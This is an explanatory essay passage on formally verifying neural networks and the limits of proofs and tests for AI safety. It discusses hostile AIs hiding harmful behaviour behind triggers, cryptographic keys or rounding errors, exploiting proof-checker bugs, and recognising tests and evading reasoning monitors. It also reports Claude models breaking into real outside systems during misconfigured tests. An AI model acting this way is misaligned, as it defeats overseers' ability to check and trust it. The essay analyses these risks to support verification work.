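A typical neuron multiplies each input by a weight, adds up the results and a constant, and outputs the total if it is positive and 0 otherwise. The last step is a function called ReLU, so ReLU(3) = 3 and ReLU(−3) = 0. In bound propagation, a verifier starts from a range of inputs and works out, layer by layer, a range that must contain each neuron's output.

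Suppose a tiny network has an input x between −1 and 1 and two neurons that each compute ReLU(x), and it outputs the first neuron's value minus the second's. The output is always 0, so it meets a specification that it never exceeds 0.1. Simple interval bounds put each neuron's output between 0 and 1, and therefore the difference between −1 and 1. These bounds are correct but too loose to prove the specification, because they allow for the first neuron giving 1 while the second gives 0. That cannot happen, since both neurons have the same input.

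A better method bounds each neuron by straight lines instead of fixed numbers. For x between −1 and 1, ReLU(x) is never above (x + 1)/2 and never below x/2, so the network's output is at most (x + 1)/2 − x/2 = 1/2. Other lower lines are also valid, but the flat line at 0 would give a weaker bound of 1, so modern tools search for good slopes automatically.

To finish the proof, the verifier splits the problem into two cases.

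- If x is at least 0, both neurons output x, and x − x = 0.
- If x is negative, both neurons output 0, and 0 − 0 = 0.

Splitting works here because the verifier can treat each neuron as an exact formula within each case. With simple intervals, the first case would still give a range from −1 to 1, and the verifier would have to cut the inputs from 0 to 1 into ten pieces of length 0.1 to prove the limit of 0.1. For a network with 100 inputs, each cut into ten pieces, the verifier would have to check 10<sup>100</sup> combinations.

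Splitting on neurons can also take a lot of computation, because each neuron that might be on or off can double the number of cases. Thirty such neurons can give a billion cases, and 300 can give 10<sup>90</sup>. Verifiers therefore split only where the bounds are too loose, a strategy called branch and bound. The textbook *Introduction to Neural Network Verification* (2021) warns that bounding methods "can make stupid mistakes due to severe overapproximations", but adds that they work well in practice.

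### NP-hardness

No known method avoids this growth in the number of cases for every network. In 2017 Katz and colleagues proved that it is NP-complete to decide whether any input makes a ReLU network violate a linear property, such as "the output never exceeds 0.1". NP is the class of yes-or-no problems for which a computer can quickly check a "yes" answer, given the right evidence. Here the evidence is a violating input, and the computer checks it by running the network on it. A problem in NP is NP-complete if a fast method for solving it would give a fast method for every problem in NP. Most experts believe that no such method exists, a conjecture written as P ≠ NP.

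The problem is hard because neurons can act as logic gates. If x and y are each 0 or 1, then ReLU(x + y − 1) is 1 exactly when both are 1, and 1 − x is 1 exactly when x is 0. Networks built from these parts can compute any logical formula. Deciding whether such a network can output 1 is the same as deciding whether the formula can be true, which is an NP-complete problem.

If P ≠ NP, every verifier that always gives the right answer is slow on some networks. As with Rice's theorem, a particular network may still be easy to verify.

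Even the shortest proof that a network is safe may be very long. A violating input is a short proof that a network is unsafe, but nobody knows of a comparably short kind of proof that works for every safe network, and most experts believe none exists. If they are right, then for any sound formal system T, there are safe networks whose shortest safety proofs in T grow faster than any fixed power of the network's size. A safe network of fixed size always has a proof in T, unlike the contradiction-searching program Q, because the proof can check every input in turn, but even the shortest proof may be too long for anyone to write out.

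### Agarwal's trilemma

Agarwal (2026) argued in *No Certificate for Alignment* that nobody can certify alignment over an unlimited range of inputs. The argument concerns three features people would like a verifier to have.

- Soundness: it never certifies a misaligned system.
- Completeness: it certifies every aligned system.
- Tractability: its running time grows no faster than a fixed power of the system's size.

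Agarwal's first theorem is that a sound and complete verifier cannot be tractable. For ReLU networks this follows from NP-hardness, assuming that P ≠ NP. For architectures that can run any program, it follows from Rice's theorem, but Agarwal notes that today's language models can't do this because their context and numerical precision are limited.

The second theorem is that a sound and tractable verifier cannot be complete. This is logically equivalent to the first theorem, since both rule out a verifier with all three properties, but Agarwal proves it differently and argues that it would hold even if P = NP. A verifier with limited time can test only finitely many inputs, and a misaligned system could give the same outputs as an aligned one on all of them. In Agarwal's example, a system takes a number between 0 and 1, outputs 1 if the number is above a threshold, and counts as aligned if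 the threshold is at most 0.05. Systems with thresholds of 0.04 and 0.06 differ only on inputs between those values, so a verifier that tests no input there cannot tell them apart.

The second theorem limits testing from outside rather than proof, because its proof assumes that the verifier can only run the system, as when a researcher can use a company's model but not inspect it. A verifier that can read the code only has to compare the threshold with 0.05. Even a tester without the code could settle almost every case by trying the input 0.05, because the output is 1 exactly when the threshold is lower. Agarwal's own introduction mentions sorting algorithms, which people can prove correct for infinitely many lists. If P = NP, a fast verifier could settle every linear property of every ReLU network from its weights.

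Agarwal also tried simple interval bounds on a network with two inputs and 32 hidden neurons, trained to output at least 0.5 throughout a square. The bounds proved this for a smaller square with 49% of the area, but failed for squares with 64% or more. Agarwal presents the failure as confirmation of the second theorem. But the network was only 95% accurate on a grid of test points, so the property may be false for the full square, and no sound verifier can prove a false property. The network is also easy to check exactly. Each hidden neuron switches on or off along a straight line, and 32 lines cut a square into at most 529 pieces. The network is linear on each piece, so a computer could check them all almost instantly.

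The paper's practical part is more useful. Any two of the three features (soundness, completeness and guaranteed speed) can be achieved together. Exact solvers lack guaranteed speed but can still handle moderate-sized components such as embedded controllers. Bound propagation lacks completeness, so it proves only some true claims about a limited region of inputs. Benchmarks and attempts by testers to provoke bad behaviour lack soundness. Agarwal recommends that every safety claim specify which feature is missing and which inputs the evidence covers.

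### Yao's alignment trap

Yao argued in *The Alignment Trap* (2025) that verification becomes intractable just when people need it most. More capable systems can do more damage, so society tolerates fewer errors. Yao's main theorem is that checking for very low error rates is coNP-complete, the counterpart of NP-completeness for questions about whether *no* violating input exists.

The proof starts from a logical formula with m variables and builds a system that is unsafe exactly on the inputs that make the formula false. There are 2<sup>m</sup> inputs, so even one unsafe input makes the error rate at least 2<sup>−m</sup>. If the permitted rate is below 2<sup>−m</sup>, the system passes only if the formula is always true, and deciding whether a formula is always true is coNP-complete.

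Yao says this makes it intractable to check for "less than one error in a million". But the proof covers that rate only if m is at most 19. A system with 19 input bits has just 524,288 possible inputs, so a computer can easily try them all. For larger systems, the proof applies only to much lower rates. A tester can also estimate an error rate by sampling. Three million random inputs without an error would give 95% confidence that the rate is below one in a million, however large the system is.

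Yao defends worst-case analysis on the grounds that a capable AI may search for the rare inputs that cause harm, and random sampling is little help against such a search. This argument confuses the worst input with the worst network. A proof of safety already covers the worst input. The hardness theorem concerns the network that is most difficult to verify, and developers can choose a different one. A hostile AI might deliberately design a successor that nobody can verify, and Yao describes how to hide harmful behaviour behind a cryptographic key. But developers who require a proof of safety would reject that successor.

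Yao's other theorems have more serious problems. One theorem is that robustly safe ReLU networks have measure zero, meaning that random weights would have no chance of producing one. Yao claims that an arbitrarily small change to the weights can always eliminate a network's safety margin. This is false when the margin is larger than required, because the margin changes continuously, as Yao notes in the proof. For example, suppose a network outputs w × ReLU(x) + b for x between 0 and 1, and a negative output is safe. For every w between −1 and 1 and b between −3 and −2, the output is at most −1, so a small enough change to the weights can't make it unsafe. In Yao's own experiment, 186 of 50,000 random linear policies (0.372%) met a looser safety standard.

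Another theorem gives the fraction of safe systems as one in 2 to the power 2<sup>m</sup>, assuming that exactly one function is safe. Usually many are, because people accept more than one answer to most questions. Only one function multiplies correctly, but engineers can still build calculators because they do not pick functions at random. Yao also claims that for any given list of alignment techniques, some system defeats them all. A technique that replaces every system with one that always gives a safe default output is a counterexample, though the resulting system would not be useful.

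### What verifiers can do now

The annual competition for neural network verifiers gives a better picture of what such proofs require in practice. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) reports results for 13 tools. The main track had 3,373 problems, each consisting of a network, a property and a time limit. The winner, α,β-CROWN, combines linear bounds with branch and bound on graphics processors. It settled 3,164 problems, or 94%, by proving 1,982 properties and finding counterexamples to 1,182. The judges marked one of its results as incorrect.

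The winner's results on some of the problem sets were as follows.

| Task | Weights and other parameters | Proved | Refuted | Unsettled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stability of a drone controller | 275 | 68 | 12 | 0 |
| Aircraft collision avoidance | 13,000 | 139 | 47 | 0 |
| Steering an aircraft on a taxiway | 203,000 | 59 | 1 | 0 |
| Small vision transformers | 68,000–76,000 | 123 | 0 | 77 |
| Traffic sign recognition | 0.9–1.8 million | 0 | 36 | 9 |
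| Images in 100 categories | 2.5–3.8 million | 127 | 33 | 40 |
| Large image classifier (VGG-16) | 138 million | 18 | 0 | 0 |

Most of the image problems concern local robustness, which means that a network gives a particular image the same label after any small change to its pixels. For VGG-16, the permitted changes ranged from a single pixel to all 150,528 pixel values.

A network's size is a poor guide to how difficult a proof will be. VGG-16 has about 2,000 times as many parameters as the vision transformers, yet the winner proved all 18 of its properties. Transformers, the architecture behind most language models, contain more kinds of nonlinear steps, which are harder to bound. The transformer problems were also unusually hard because their designers had removed images that a simple method could verify. Another tool, ACT, reported proofs for all 200 of these problems. But the designers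 had also removed most images with counterexamples, so a faulty tool that reported a proof for every problem could have got the same score.

AI is already reducing the work of building verifiers. The runner-up, Vibecheck, settled 3,108 problems with no incorrect results, and its developers built it in two months with the AI coding tool Claude Code. But the largest network in the competition was still about 1/500 the size of a language model with 70 billion parameters.

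### Shorter proofs from understanding the network

A proof about a network does not require knowing how the network does its job, but that knowledge can shorten the proof. *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability* (Gross, Agrawal and colleagues, 2024) tested this on 151 small transformers trained to find the largest of four whole numbers from 0 to 63. Mechanistic interpretability means working out from the weights what algorithm a network uses. Each model had one layer with one attention head, a component that controls how much each number in the list influences the answer.

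On average, the models were right for 99.92% of the 16.8 million possible lists. They used a simple algorithm in which a number's influence grew about 3.4-fold with each step up in size, so the largest number dominated and the attention head copied it to the output.

Gross and colleagues wrote programs that calculate a lower bound on a network's accuracy from its weights, and proved that the bound never exceeds the true accuracy. They measured the length of each proof by the number of arithmetic operations in the calculation.

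| Method | Operations | Average proved accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Try every list | 2<sup>47</sup>, about 140 trillion | 99.92% |
| Check only lists with at most three different numbers | 2<sup>25</sup>, about 34 million | 95.3% |
| Also use approximations based on the algorithm | 2<sup>21</sup>, about 2 million | 70.2% |

The second method works because the attention head takes a weighted average, so two distracting numbers together cannot distort the model's output more than the worse of them could alone. To prove that the model finds 50 in the list 50, 7, 23, 11, it is enough to check lists made from 50, the final 11 and only one of the other two numbers. This makes the proof about four million times shorter and lowers the accuracy it guarantees by less than five percentage points.

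The third method replaces some exact calculations with approximations and assumes the worst about the errors. The bounds were tighter for models that matched the approximations more closely. But when Gross and colleagues approximated three of a model's matrices separately, the worst-case error was orders of magnitude larger than the actual one, and the bound on accuracy became worthless. For example, a hundred errors of one unit each, with random signs, usually add up to about 10 units, but a proof that uses no information about the signs must allow for 100.

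This is a serious problem for larger networks, where errors can build up in many more places. Gross and colleagues suspect there is often no short explanation of why the errors cancel out, and suggest replacing worst-case proofs with heuristic arguments about typical errors.

The first method, trying every list, was feasible only for lists of up to four numbers, because a fifth would multiply the number of lists by 64. With the second method, doubling the length of the list only quadruples the work. The researchers checked their approach on another 604 models with lists of various lengths, but these models were still far simpler than ordinary language models, which have many layers and other components. *Evaluating Explanations* (2025) cites later work with the same method by Wu and colleagues and by Jaburi and colleagues. It recommends the method for grading explanations of networks, because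 better explanations give shorter proofs and tighter bounds.

### How these properties compare with friendliness

A proof of local robustness covers one image and its close neighbours. One of the vision transformers in the competition labels only about 60% of new images correctly, so proving that its label for one photograph is stable gives no reason to trust its label for another. An accuracy bound covers all inputs, but only on average. A model that is right for 99.92% of lists still gets about 13,000 wrong, and in a medical system those errors could be fatal.

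Stability is not always desirable. "Take these pills" and "Do not take these pills" differ by two words, but a good assistant must treat them very differently. *From Transformers to Weighted Automata* argues that a strict limit on how fast a model's output can change would prevent the sharp shifts of attention that many tasks require.

*BEAVER* (2025) describes a verifier for properties closer to friendliness. It checks language models with 4 to 70 billion parameters for leaks of private data, insecure code and toxic text. Full verification at this scale is generally considered infeasible, so the tool only has to check the token sequences whose probability exceeds a chosen tolerance. With a tolerance of one in a million, it could fail to check a harmful reply that has a probability of one in ten million. If a billion people sent the same prompt, about 100 of them would get that reply.

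A few competition problems include a simple world model. In one, a controller uses camera images to steer an aircraft along a taxiway. Nobody can list every image the camera might produce, so researchers joined the controller to a second network that generates images from the aircraft's position, its heading and two numbers that represent changes in the surroundings. The combined network has only four inputs, which makes verification practical. But the proofs cover only images that the second network can generate, which may not include a fuel truck parked across the taxiway. They also show only that the steering commands stay close to those given by a simple formula. Proving that the aircraft stays on the taxiway would also require a proof about how it moves.

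## How a proved claim can be false of the running machine

A proof about a neural network or a hospital pump applies to a mathematical model. Even if the proof is correct, the physical machine may differ from that model in ways that nobody wrote down. The proof may also contain a mistake, or the program that checks it may have a bug.

In 2013 Luke Muehlhauser, then the head of MIRI, gave two reasons why no system can be "provably secure" in the strongest sense. The formal requirements may leave out something that matters, and the proof may contain an error. Both had already happened in cryptography. Rabin's theorem did not cover attackers who trick a user into decrypting a message, and the proof for the 2007 signature scheme contained an error that its inventors overlooked.

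Rabin's theorem is also weaker than the phrase "provably secure" suggests. Nobody has proved that factoring large numbers is hard, so a fast attack may exist.

Other attacks use information that the formal requirements ignore. In 1998 Daniel Bleichenbacher showed how to attack an early version of the RSA encryption system by studying the error messages returned after failed attempts. Attackers can also measure the power a chip uses or the radiation it gives off. If a chip draws slightly more power when it processes a 1 than a 0, a recording of its power use may reveal a secret key.

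Muehlhauser applied both doubts to friendliness but still wanted proofs, because they give more confidence than people could otherwise have. According to the post, a proven Friendly AI design might work, but "if we don't prove it correct, it definitely won't work." The second claim is too strong, since a system can be safe without a proof. MIRI did not expect to verify a whole AI system and suggested that designers might verify only a top layer that controls the rest.

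### Fetzer's objection to program verification

The philosopher James Fetzer had made a more radical objection 25 years earlier. Tony Hoare, one of the founders of program verification, had claimed that people can in principle work out every consequence of running a program from its text by deduction alone. Fetzer (1988), in *Program verification*, replied that this confuses an algorithm, an abstract structure that people can prove theorems about, with a running program, which is part of a chain of physical causes and whose behavior people learn about from experience. He concluded that a completely reliable guarantee of a program's performance is "not even a theoretical possibility".

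In an older example from Ludwig Wittgenstein, an engineering drawing of a connecting rod contains nothing that corresponds to the rod expanding or contracting. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Philosophy of Computer Science* compares the drawing with the abstract machines that programmers reason about, which never overheat or explode.

Fetzer's article caused an uproar. Ten researchers called it "ill-informed, irresponsible, and dangerous" in a letter, *Editorial Process Verification* (Ardis, Basili et al., 1989). They said that nobody in the field had promised absolute guarantees, and that researchers had already applied verification to compilers, operating systems and hardware. Fetzer answered that these are physical things too, so any proof about them depends on assumptions about how they behave. He denied having called verification useless, but said that nobody should pursue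 it in the false belief that it can guarantee performance.

Other replies accepted the gap and argued about its size. Barwise (1989) summarised several of them in *Mathematical Proofs of Computer System Correctness*. Bevier, Smith and Young argued that verifiers can describe a computer down to its logic gates, and that physical gates behave so much like their mathematical counterparts that the remaining gap hardly matters. They saw verification as a physical science that aims at very accurate predictions. Dobson and Randell regarded a proof as evidence that a program will run correctly, because it rules out certain kinds of error.

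Barwise, a logician, thought that Fetzer had described a feature of all applied mathematics. A theorem about a model applies to the world only as far as the model fits the world, and usually nobody can prove that it does. Barwise used the term "Fallacy of Identification" for the mistake of treating a model as identical to the thing it describes. But engineers still use mathematics to build bridges, and models of computers are better than most because people designed the machines.

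The computer scientist Peter Ladkin (2019) pointed out in *Fetzer* that verifying a program means comparing it with a specification, and that every program satisfies a specification that permits everything. Fetzer's claim therefore cannot hold for every specification. But any useful specification rules out some physical event, such as an overdose, and Fetzer's claim does apply to those specifications.

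Fetzer was right that a proof cannot make the behaviour of a physical machine certain. How much this matters depends on how strong the evidence is that the model used in the proof fits reality. That evidence is very good for logic gates and much worse for a world model that includes people.

Barwise also suggested that axioms close to the truth lead to conclusions close to the truth, provided that the world is "continuous enough". Computers often don't meet this condition. Suppose a pump stores a dose of 1 milligram as the binary number 00000001. If a fault changes only the first digit, the stored dose becomes 10000001, which is 129 milligrams.

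### Assumptions about hardware and surroundings

Such faults happen, and attackers can cause them. In 2014 Yoongu Kim and colleagues showed that a program can flip bits in a memory chip by repeatedly reading neighbouring rows, even if it has no permission to write to the memory it changes. They produced errors in 110 of the 129 memory modules they tested.

Even the proof of seL4, probably the best-known piece of verified software, depends on assumptions about the machine that runs it. seL4 is an operating-system kernel, the program that decides which other programs may use which parts of a computer's memory. In 2009 Gerwin Klein and colleagues completed a computer-checked proof that its roughly 8,700 lines of C code do what the specification requires. They stated that they assumed the hardware, the compiler and some 600 lines of low-level code were correct. Assuming that the hardware is correct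 involves many smaller assumptions, more than anyone can list, such as that memory keeps its contents until a program writes to it.

In January 2018 researchers announced an attack called Meltdown, which broke another assumption. To save time, many processors briefly worked with data before checking whether the program was allowed to see it. The processor then discarded the result, but the data affected how quickly later memory accesses ran, so a program could read the kernel's secrets by timing them. The seL4 proof was still correct, but it did not cover these timings, and the developers had to add a separate defence.

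Engineers can remove some assumptions by proving more. Leip (2026), in *Announcing Zellic's and V12's Work on x86 Binary Formal Verification*, described a proof that covers a compiled program running on Linux from start to finish. The proof is about the machine code itself, so it holds even if the compiler had bugs, but it still needs a model of what each processor instruction does.

Assumptions about a system's surroundings can fail in the same way. *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents*, published by Anthropic in September 2026, reported that Claude models had broken into real outside systems during tests that were supposed to be simulations, because a misconfiguration had connected them to the internet. A proof that nothing in those tests could affect the outside world would have assumed that the tests were isolated, which was false.

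### Unverified parts around a verified core

Most verified software also depends on unverified code. In 2017, Pedro Fonseca and colleagues examined three verified distributed systems, which are programs that keep several computers in agreement, for example about the contents of a database. They found 16 bugs, some of which crashed servers or gave users wrong results. Eleven were in the thin layer of unverified code that connects the verified part to the network and the disk, three were in the specifications and two were in the verification tools. The researchers found no errors in the verified protocols.

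In 2011 Xuejun Yang and colleagues reported testing C compilers with millions of random programs and finding more than 325 previously unknown bugs. One of the compilers was CompCert, whose central part is proved to preserve the meaning of the program. That part had none of the errors the researchers found in the same part of every other compiler. The bugs they did find in CompCert came from unverified code and from an incomplete model of the processor. For example, the model left out the lower limit of −32,768 on a field in one instruction, and CompCert put −44,432 in that field. Another tool caught the mistake before the program could run.

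Verification clearly works, since bugs were rare or absent in the verified parts. For an AI system, the unverified parts might include the code that loads the weights, the software that schedules work on the chips and the connection between an output filter and the pump it controls. Even a perfect filter can't stop commands that reach the pump by another route.

Even Lean has had a mismatch between its mathematics and its compiled code. Trail of Bits' *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin* (2026) describes a Lean function that extracts part of a text. If the starting position is astronomically far past the end of the text, the function's logical definition gives an empty text, but the compiled code returned the whole text. Lean has an optional feature that lets a proof rely on the result of running compiled code, so someone could prove both that the result was empty and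 that it was not. Trail of Bits used this contradiction to derive a very short "proof" of Fermat's Last Theorem.

Lean's kernel was not at fault. A proof that uses the optional feature has an extra axiom in its list of assumptions, so readers can see that they also have to trust the compiler. The Riemann proof depends on only the three standard axioms, so this bug could not have affected it.

### Rounding errors in neural networks

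Many proofs about neural networks treat the weights and signals as exact numbers, but computers round them. Near 100 million, a common 32-bit format can represent only every eighth whole number. Suppose the last neuron of a network adds 100,000,000, then 1, then −100,000,000. The exact total is 1, but the computer rounds the first sum back to 100,000,000 and gets 0. If it adds the two large numbers first, it gets 1.

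If the specification requires an output of at least 0.5, a proof with exact numbers succeeds, but the running network may violate the specification because its output depends on the order of the additions. That order can differ between chips and even between versions of the same software.

Kai Jia and Martin Rinard showed in 2020 that real verifiers can prove claims that are false of the running network. They used image-recognition networks and a verifier that was supposed to give exact answers. They adjusted the brightness of an image until the verifier could only just prove that small changes would not alter the network's label. For several images, they then found a change covered by the proof that did alter the label when the network ran.

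The following year, Dániel Zombori and colleagues used rounding to hide harmful behaviour. Their network mislabelled any image containing a certain pattern, and the verifier missed it. This is more worrying than an accidental error, because a hostile AI that designs its own successor could use the same trick.

Verifiers can avoid the problem by rounding every lower bound down and every upper bound up, so that the range always contains the true value. The bounds must also allow for rounding on the chip that will run the network. A simpler precaution is to require a margin at least as large as the worst possible rounding error. If rounding can change the output by at most 0.01, a proof that the exact output is at least 0.51 also guarantees that the computed output is at least 0.5. Both methods make some true claims harder to prove.

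### Why the author of a proof can be hostile

Proof checkers have made Muehlhauser's other doubt, that the proof itself might be wrong, much less serious. A single step is simple to check. For example, under one common rule, "B" follows from "A" and "if A, then B", so the checker only has to confirm that both earlier lines are there and have the right form.

Proof assistants usually check proofs in a small kernel and treat all other software as untrusted. In *Why is it all in the kernel?*, Paulson (2026) describes the method that the computer scientist Robin Milner developed half a century ago, in which only the kernel can create a theorem. Other programs can use any method to search for proofs, but the kernel must carry out each step. A bug in the search may therefore waste time, but it cannot create a false theorem. Lean also stores complete proofs so that separate checkers can recheck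 them.

As with proof-carrying code, the honesty of the proof's author doesn't matter, provided that T is sound and the checker works. If a hostile AI submits false proofs that a dangerous program is safe, the checker will reject them all, however many it submits.

A hostile author still has other options. It can prove a statement that seems to guarantee safety but leaves out the harm it plans. It can also try to persuade the people who read the proof, so a machine should do the checking. Lean files can also contain programs that run while a computer prepares the proof for checking. When Anthropic asked Kevin Buzzard, author of the Xena blog, to look at 13 million lines of AI-written Lean code, he first put them in a sandbox, an isolated part of his computer, because such code could in theory delete all his files. Finally, a hostile author can look for a bug in the checker.

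### A false proof that two checkers accepted

The Collatz conjecture is that any positive whole number eventually reaches 1 if you keep halving it when it is even and tripling it and adding 1 when it is odd. On 25 July 2026 Ramana Kumar published an AI-assisted "disproof". Both Lean's kernel and nanoda, an independent checker written in another programming language, accepted it, but it was wrong.

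*Postmortem for Kernel Soundness Bug #14576* (de Moura, 2026), by Lean's creator, explains how this happened. The kernel failed to check one part of a certain kind of definition. nanoda did check that part, but a week-old version of it had an unrelated bug, and the false proof was built to exploit both bugs. The Lean team had a fix ready an hour after someone reported the kernel bug. Kumar thought the timing was a coincidence but could not rule out that the AI had seen the report of the nanoda bug.

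Paulson took the episode as evidence against independent checkers, and wrote on 30 July that he knew of no case where one had caught an error that a kernel had missed. Two days later, de Moura reported several such cases. A researcher at OpenAI had used an AI specialised in cybersecurity to look for more mistakes in Lean's kernel, and the independent checker nanoda caught every mistake the AI found.

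A second checker protects better against honest mistakes than against deliberate deception. If two checkers each miss one flawed proof in a thousand, and their errors are independent, both will miss only one in a million. But an author trying to get a flawed proof accepted can study both programs and write one that exploits a bug in each, so the one-in-a-million figure no longer applies.

The Lean team has since tried to rule out such bugs by proof. *Lean Now Ships with Verified Kernels* (de Moura, 2026) reports that Claude wrote the checker con-leche and proved it consistent, under Breitner's close supervision. Lean's official kernel checked that proof, which is slightly circular, because a bug in the official kernel could have let through a false proof about con-leche, and T cannot prove its own soundness in any case. Bugs could also remain in the compiler that turns con-leche into machine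 code. Breitner therefore used AI to translate con-leche into Rust and to prove that the translation follows the same method. Someone who uses both versions is protected unless both compilers have a bug that lets the same false proof through.

### From 20 years of work to 11 days

Checkers like these are still far more reliable than human readers. Gwern's *The Existential Risk of Math Errors* collects stories about errors in published mathematics. Ralph Boas, an editor of a reviewing journal, reportedly said that most new results were true but perhaps half the proofs were wrong. Olga Taussky-Todd spent three years correcting the papers of the great mathematician David Hilbert before they were reprinted. She could repair all but one without major changes to the theorems.

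Gwern infers that mathematicians have a good sense of which claims are true, even when their proofs fail. This gives little comfort about AI safety, because Hilbert chose theorems that he had other reasons to believe, while an AI that wants people to run it would choose whatever claim helps it. An error in the AI's proof would therefore be a much stronger reason to suspect that the claim is false than an error in one of Hilbert's.

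Writing a proof that a machine can check used to take a great deal of labour, but this has changed quickly, as two examples in Hales's *What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover* (2026) show. The formal proof of the Kepler conjecture, about the densest way to stack balls, took around 20 years of human work and runs to 500,000 lines. In 2026 an AI at Anthropic produced a 13-million-line formal proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in 11 days. According to Xena's *FLT* (2026), this completed a 20-year-old list of 100 theorems for researchers to formalise.

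Those proofs formalized known arguments, but Alpöge's proof of the Riemann hypothesis, found with Claude, was new. It has 17 million lines in 175,187 files and takes up about 62 gigabytes in the form that checkers read. Sutherland recorded that nanoda accepted it after 28 minutes on a large computer and con-leche after just over three minutes.

The Lean and Mathlib communities certified the proof the day after its release, long before people understood the argument. Rubinstein (2026), in *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*, repeated the checks on the University of Waterloo's computers and began a guide for human readers. The guide's 22 November draft was 265 pages long and still relied on 13 claims that it did not prove outright.

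In 1979 DeMillo, Lipton and Perlis argued that program verification would fail because nobody would read the proofs. They said that mathematicians find errors by discussing each other's work, but that proofs about programs are too long and boring to attract readers. People trust the Riemann proof without having read it, which answers this objection. Finding and checking long proofs is therefore much less of an obstacle to proving an AI system safe than it was in 2013, although a proof about a large neural network could still be too long for any computer. Avigad, Buzzard and colleagues, who include some of Lean's leading users, agree in *How to Formalize All of Mathematics* (2026) that AI has become "remarkably good at proving theorems", but warn that formalising everything in a hurry could do lasting damage.

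### Reading the statement

A person still has to read the statement that was proved. This was easy for the Riemann hypothesis, whose Lean statement fits on two lines. It uses the zeta function, which takes one complex number and gives another. The statement is that if the zeta function is 0 at a number s, and s is neither 1 nor one of −2, −4, −6 and so on, then the real part of s is 1/2. *Formalizing zeta and L-functions in Lean* (David Loeffler and Michael Stoll, 2025) described this statement more than a year before the proof appeared, so Claude had no influence on the wording.

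Even a short statement can be wrong. Xena gives a two-line version of Fermat's Last Theorem, which says that no whole numbers a, b and c satisfy a<sup>n</sup> + b<sup>n</sup> = c<sup>n</sup> when n is 3 or more. A Lean expert would notice at once that this is false, because these whole numbers include 0 in Lean, and 0<sup>n</sup> + 0<sup>n</sup> = 0<sup>n</sup>.

Longer statements are much harder to read. One formal statement of the Hodge conjecture, a famous problem in geometry, relies on over 10,000 lines of definitions that are not yet in Mathlib. An AI system from the company Axiom recently proved the classification of finite simple groups, which lists the building blocks of a large part of algebra. About 5,600 lines of AI-written definitions determine what that theorem means, and Buzzard had met nobody who claimed to have carefully checked all the important ones. He wrote that by far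 the best evidence that the statement is right is that Axiom's system proved it.

This is good evidence in the case of the groups. The theorem is that the list is complete, so a mistake in one of the definitions would probably make it false, and a false statement has no proof in a sound system. A safety specification is different, because leaving something out of it usually makes the proof easier. If a specification for a medical AI doesn't count addiction as a harm, the AI has one less thing to avoid, and the proof may succeed because of the mistake.

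People can test a specification by checking how it classifies particular cases. Trying a few small numbers, including 0, would have exposed the faulty version of Fermat's theorem. Similarly, doctors could describe a hundred treatments they consider harmful and check whether the formal definition of harm covers them all. An AI could suggest further cases, but people would have to decide which ones count as harm.

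## Grounds for trust when there is no proof

People already rely on AI systems that nobody has proved friendly. Any justification for doing so has to come from something other than a proof. The usual evidence is that the system behaved well in tests.

### What tests can show

The philosopher Marcus Arvan argues that tests can never justify trust in a powerful AI system. In Scientific American's *AI Is Too Unpredictable to Behave According to Human Goals* (2025), he compares two rules that an AI might have learned. One is to tell humans the truth. The other is to tell the truth until it gains power over humanity at midnight on 1 January 2026, and then to lie. Everything people observe before that date fits both rules. More tests would not help, because any finite set of results fits infinitely many rules, including harmful ones.

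The same argument works against every prediction about the world. The philosopher Nelson Goodman invented the word "grue" for things that are green if first examined before a certain date, and blue otherwise. All the emeralds examined so far are both green and grue, but nobody expects emeralds first examined after that date to be blue. People reasonably prefer the rule without an arbitrary date in it. Arvan's own remedy is to control AI as society controls people, through police, military and social practices that reward good behaviour and deter bad behaviour. This also relies on learning from experience, because deterrence works only if past behaviour is some guide to how an AI will respond to penalties.

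However, AI differs from emeralds in a way that supports Arvan's argument. If an AI has a harmful goal and knows that people would stop it from pursuing that goal too early, it has a reason to wait for a certain date or trigger, so the choice is not arbitrary. The Alignment Research Center (ARC), a research organisation that studies how to predict the behaviour of neural networks, makes a similar distinction in *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research* (2026). Unlike the laws of nature, a network's weights were adjusted in training to look good to people, and quite possibly to fool them.

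A clean test record is therefore stronger evidence against some flaws than others. Suppose engineers start with a 1% suspicion that an AI has a flaw that appears at random in one test out of 100. If the AI passes 1,000 tests, the probability that it has the flaw falls to about one in 2.3 million. Now suppose they have a 1% suspicion that the AI would do harm in real use but recognises every test and behaves well in it. A friendly AI would also pass all 1,000 tests, so the probability stays at 1%. If the harmful AI instead failed to recognise one test in 100 on average, and did harm each time, passing all 1,000 would again lower the probability to about one in 2.3 million.

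Current models recognise some tests. OpenAI's system card for GPT-6.2 Astra, quoted by Zvi Mowshowitz in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol: The System Card* (November 2026), reports that the model showed more signs of knowing when it was being evaluated. In some tests it was also better at evading monitors that read its reasoning. This makes good test results weaker evidence, though it does not show that the model behaves worse when it thinks nobody is testing it.

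Testers can make their tests more realistic, for example by changing the computer's clock. But an AI could wait for a sign that they cannot fake, such as the prime factors of a number too large for anyone to factor. In *Low probability estimation*, Hilton (2025) used the example of a model that behaves normally until it detects that the year is 2032, and argued for examining the model's internals instead.

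Arvan denies that inspecting a system's internals can help either, but the argument about past behaviour does not establish that. Two programs that have behaved identically so far can have different code, and someone who reads the code may find that only one of them checks the date. In practice, this is harder with a neural network, because its behaviour is not written out in lines of code that someone could read.

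### Probabilities for unproved statements

The trillionth digit of π is fixed, but someone who has not computed it can still sensibly give a 50% probability that it is even. Logical induction, the market-based algorithm, assigns probabilities to mathematical statements systematically, and mathematicians do it informally when they judge that a conjecture is probably true.

*Formalizing the presumption of independence* (Christiano, Neyman and Xu, 2022) studies one common way to reach such judgments, which is to multiply the probabilities of two events when nobody knows of any connection between them. One example is twin primes, pairs of primes that differ by 2, such as 11 and 13. Near 10,000, about one number in nine is prime. If "x is prime" and "x + 2 is prime" were independent, about one number in 85 would start a pair, giving about one pair between 10,000 and 10,100. Known connections,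 such as the fact that x + 2 is odd whenever x is, raise the general estimate by about 30%. There are four pairs in this range, which is a little lucky but not astonishing. The expected number of pairs keeps growing as the numbers get larger, so the argument gives a probability of 100% that there are infinitely many.

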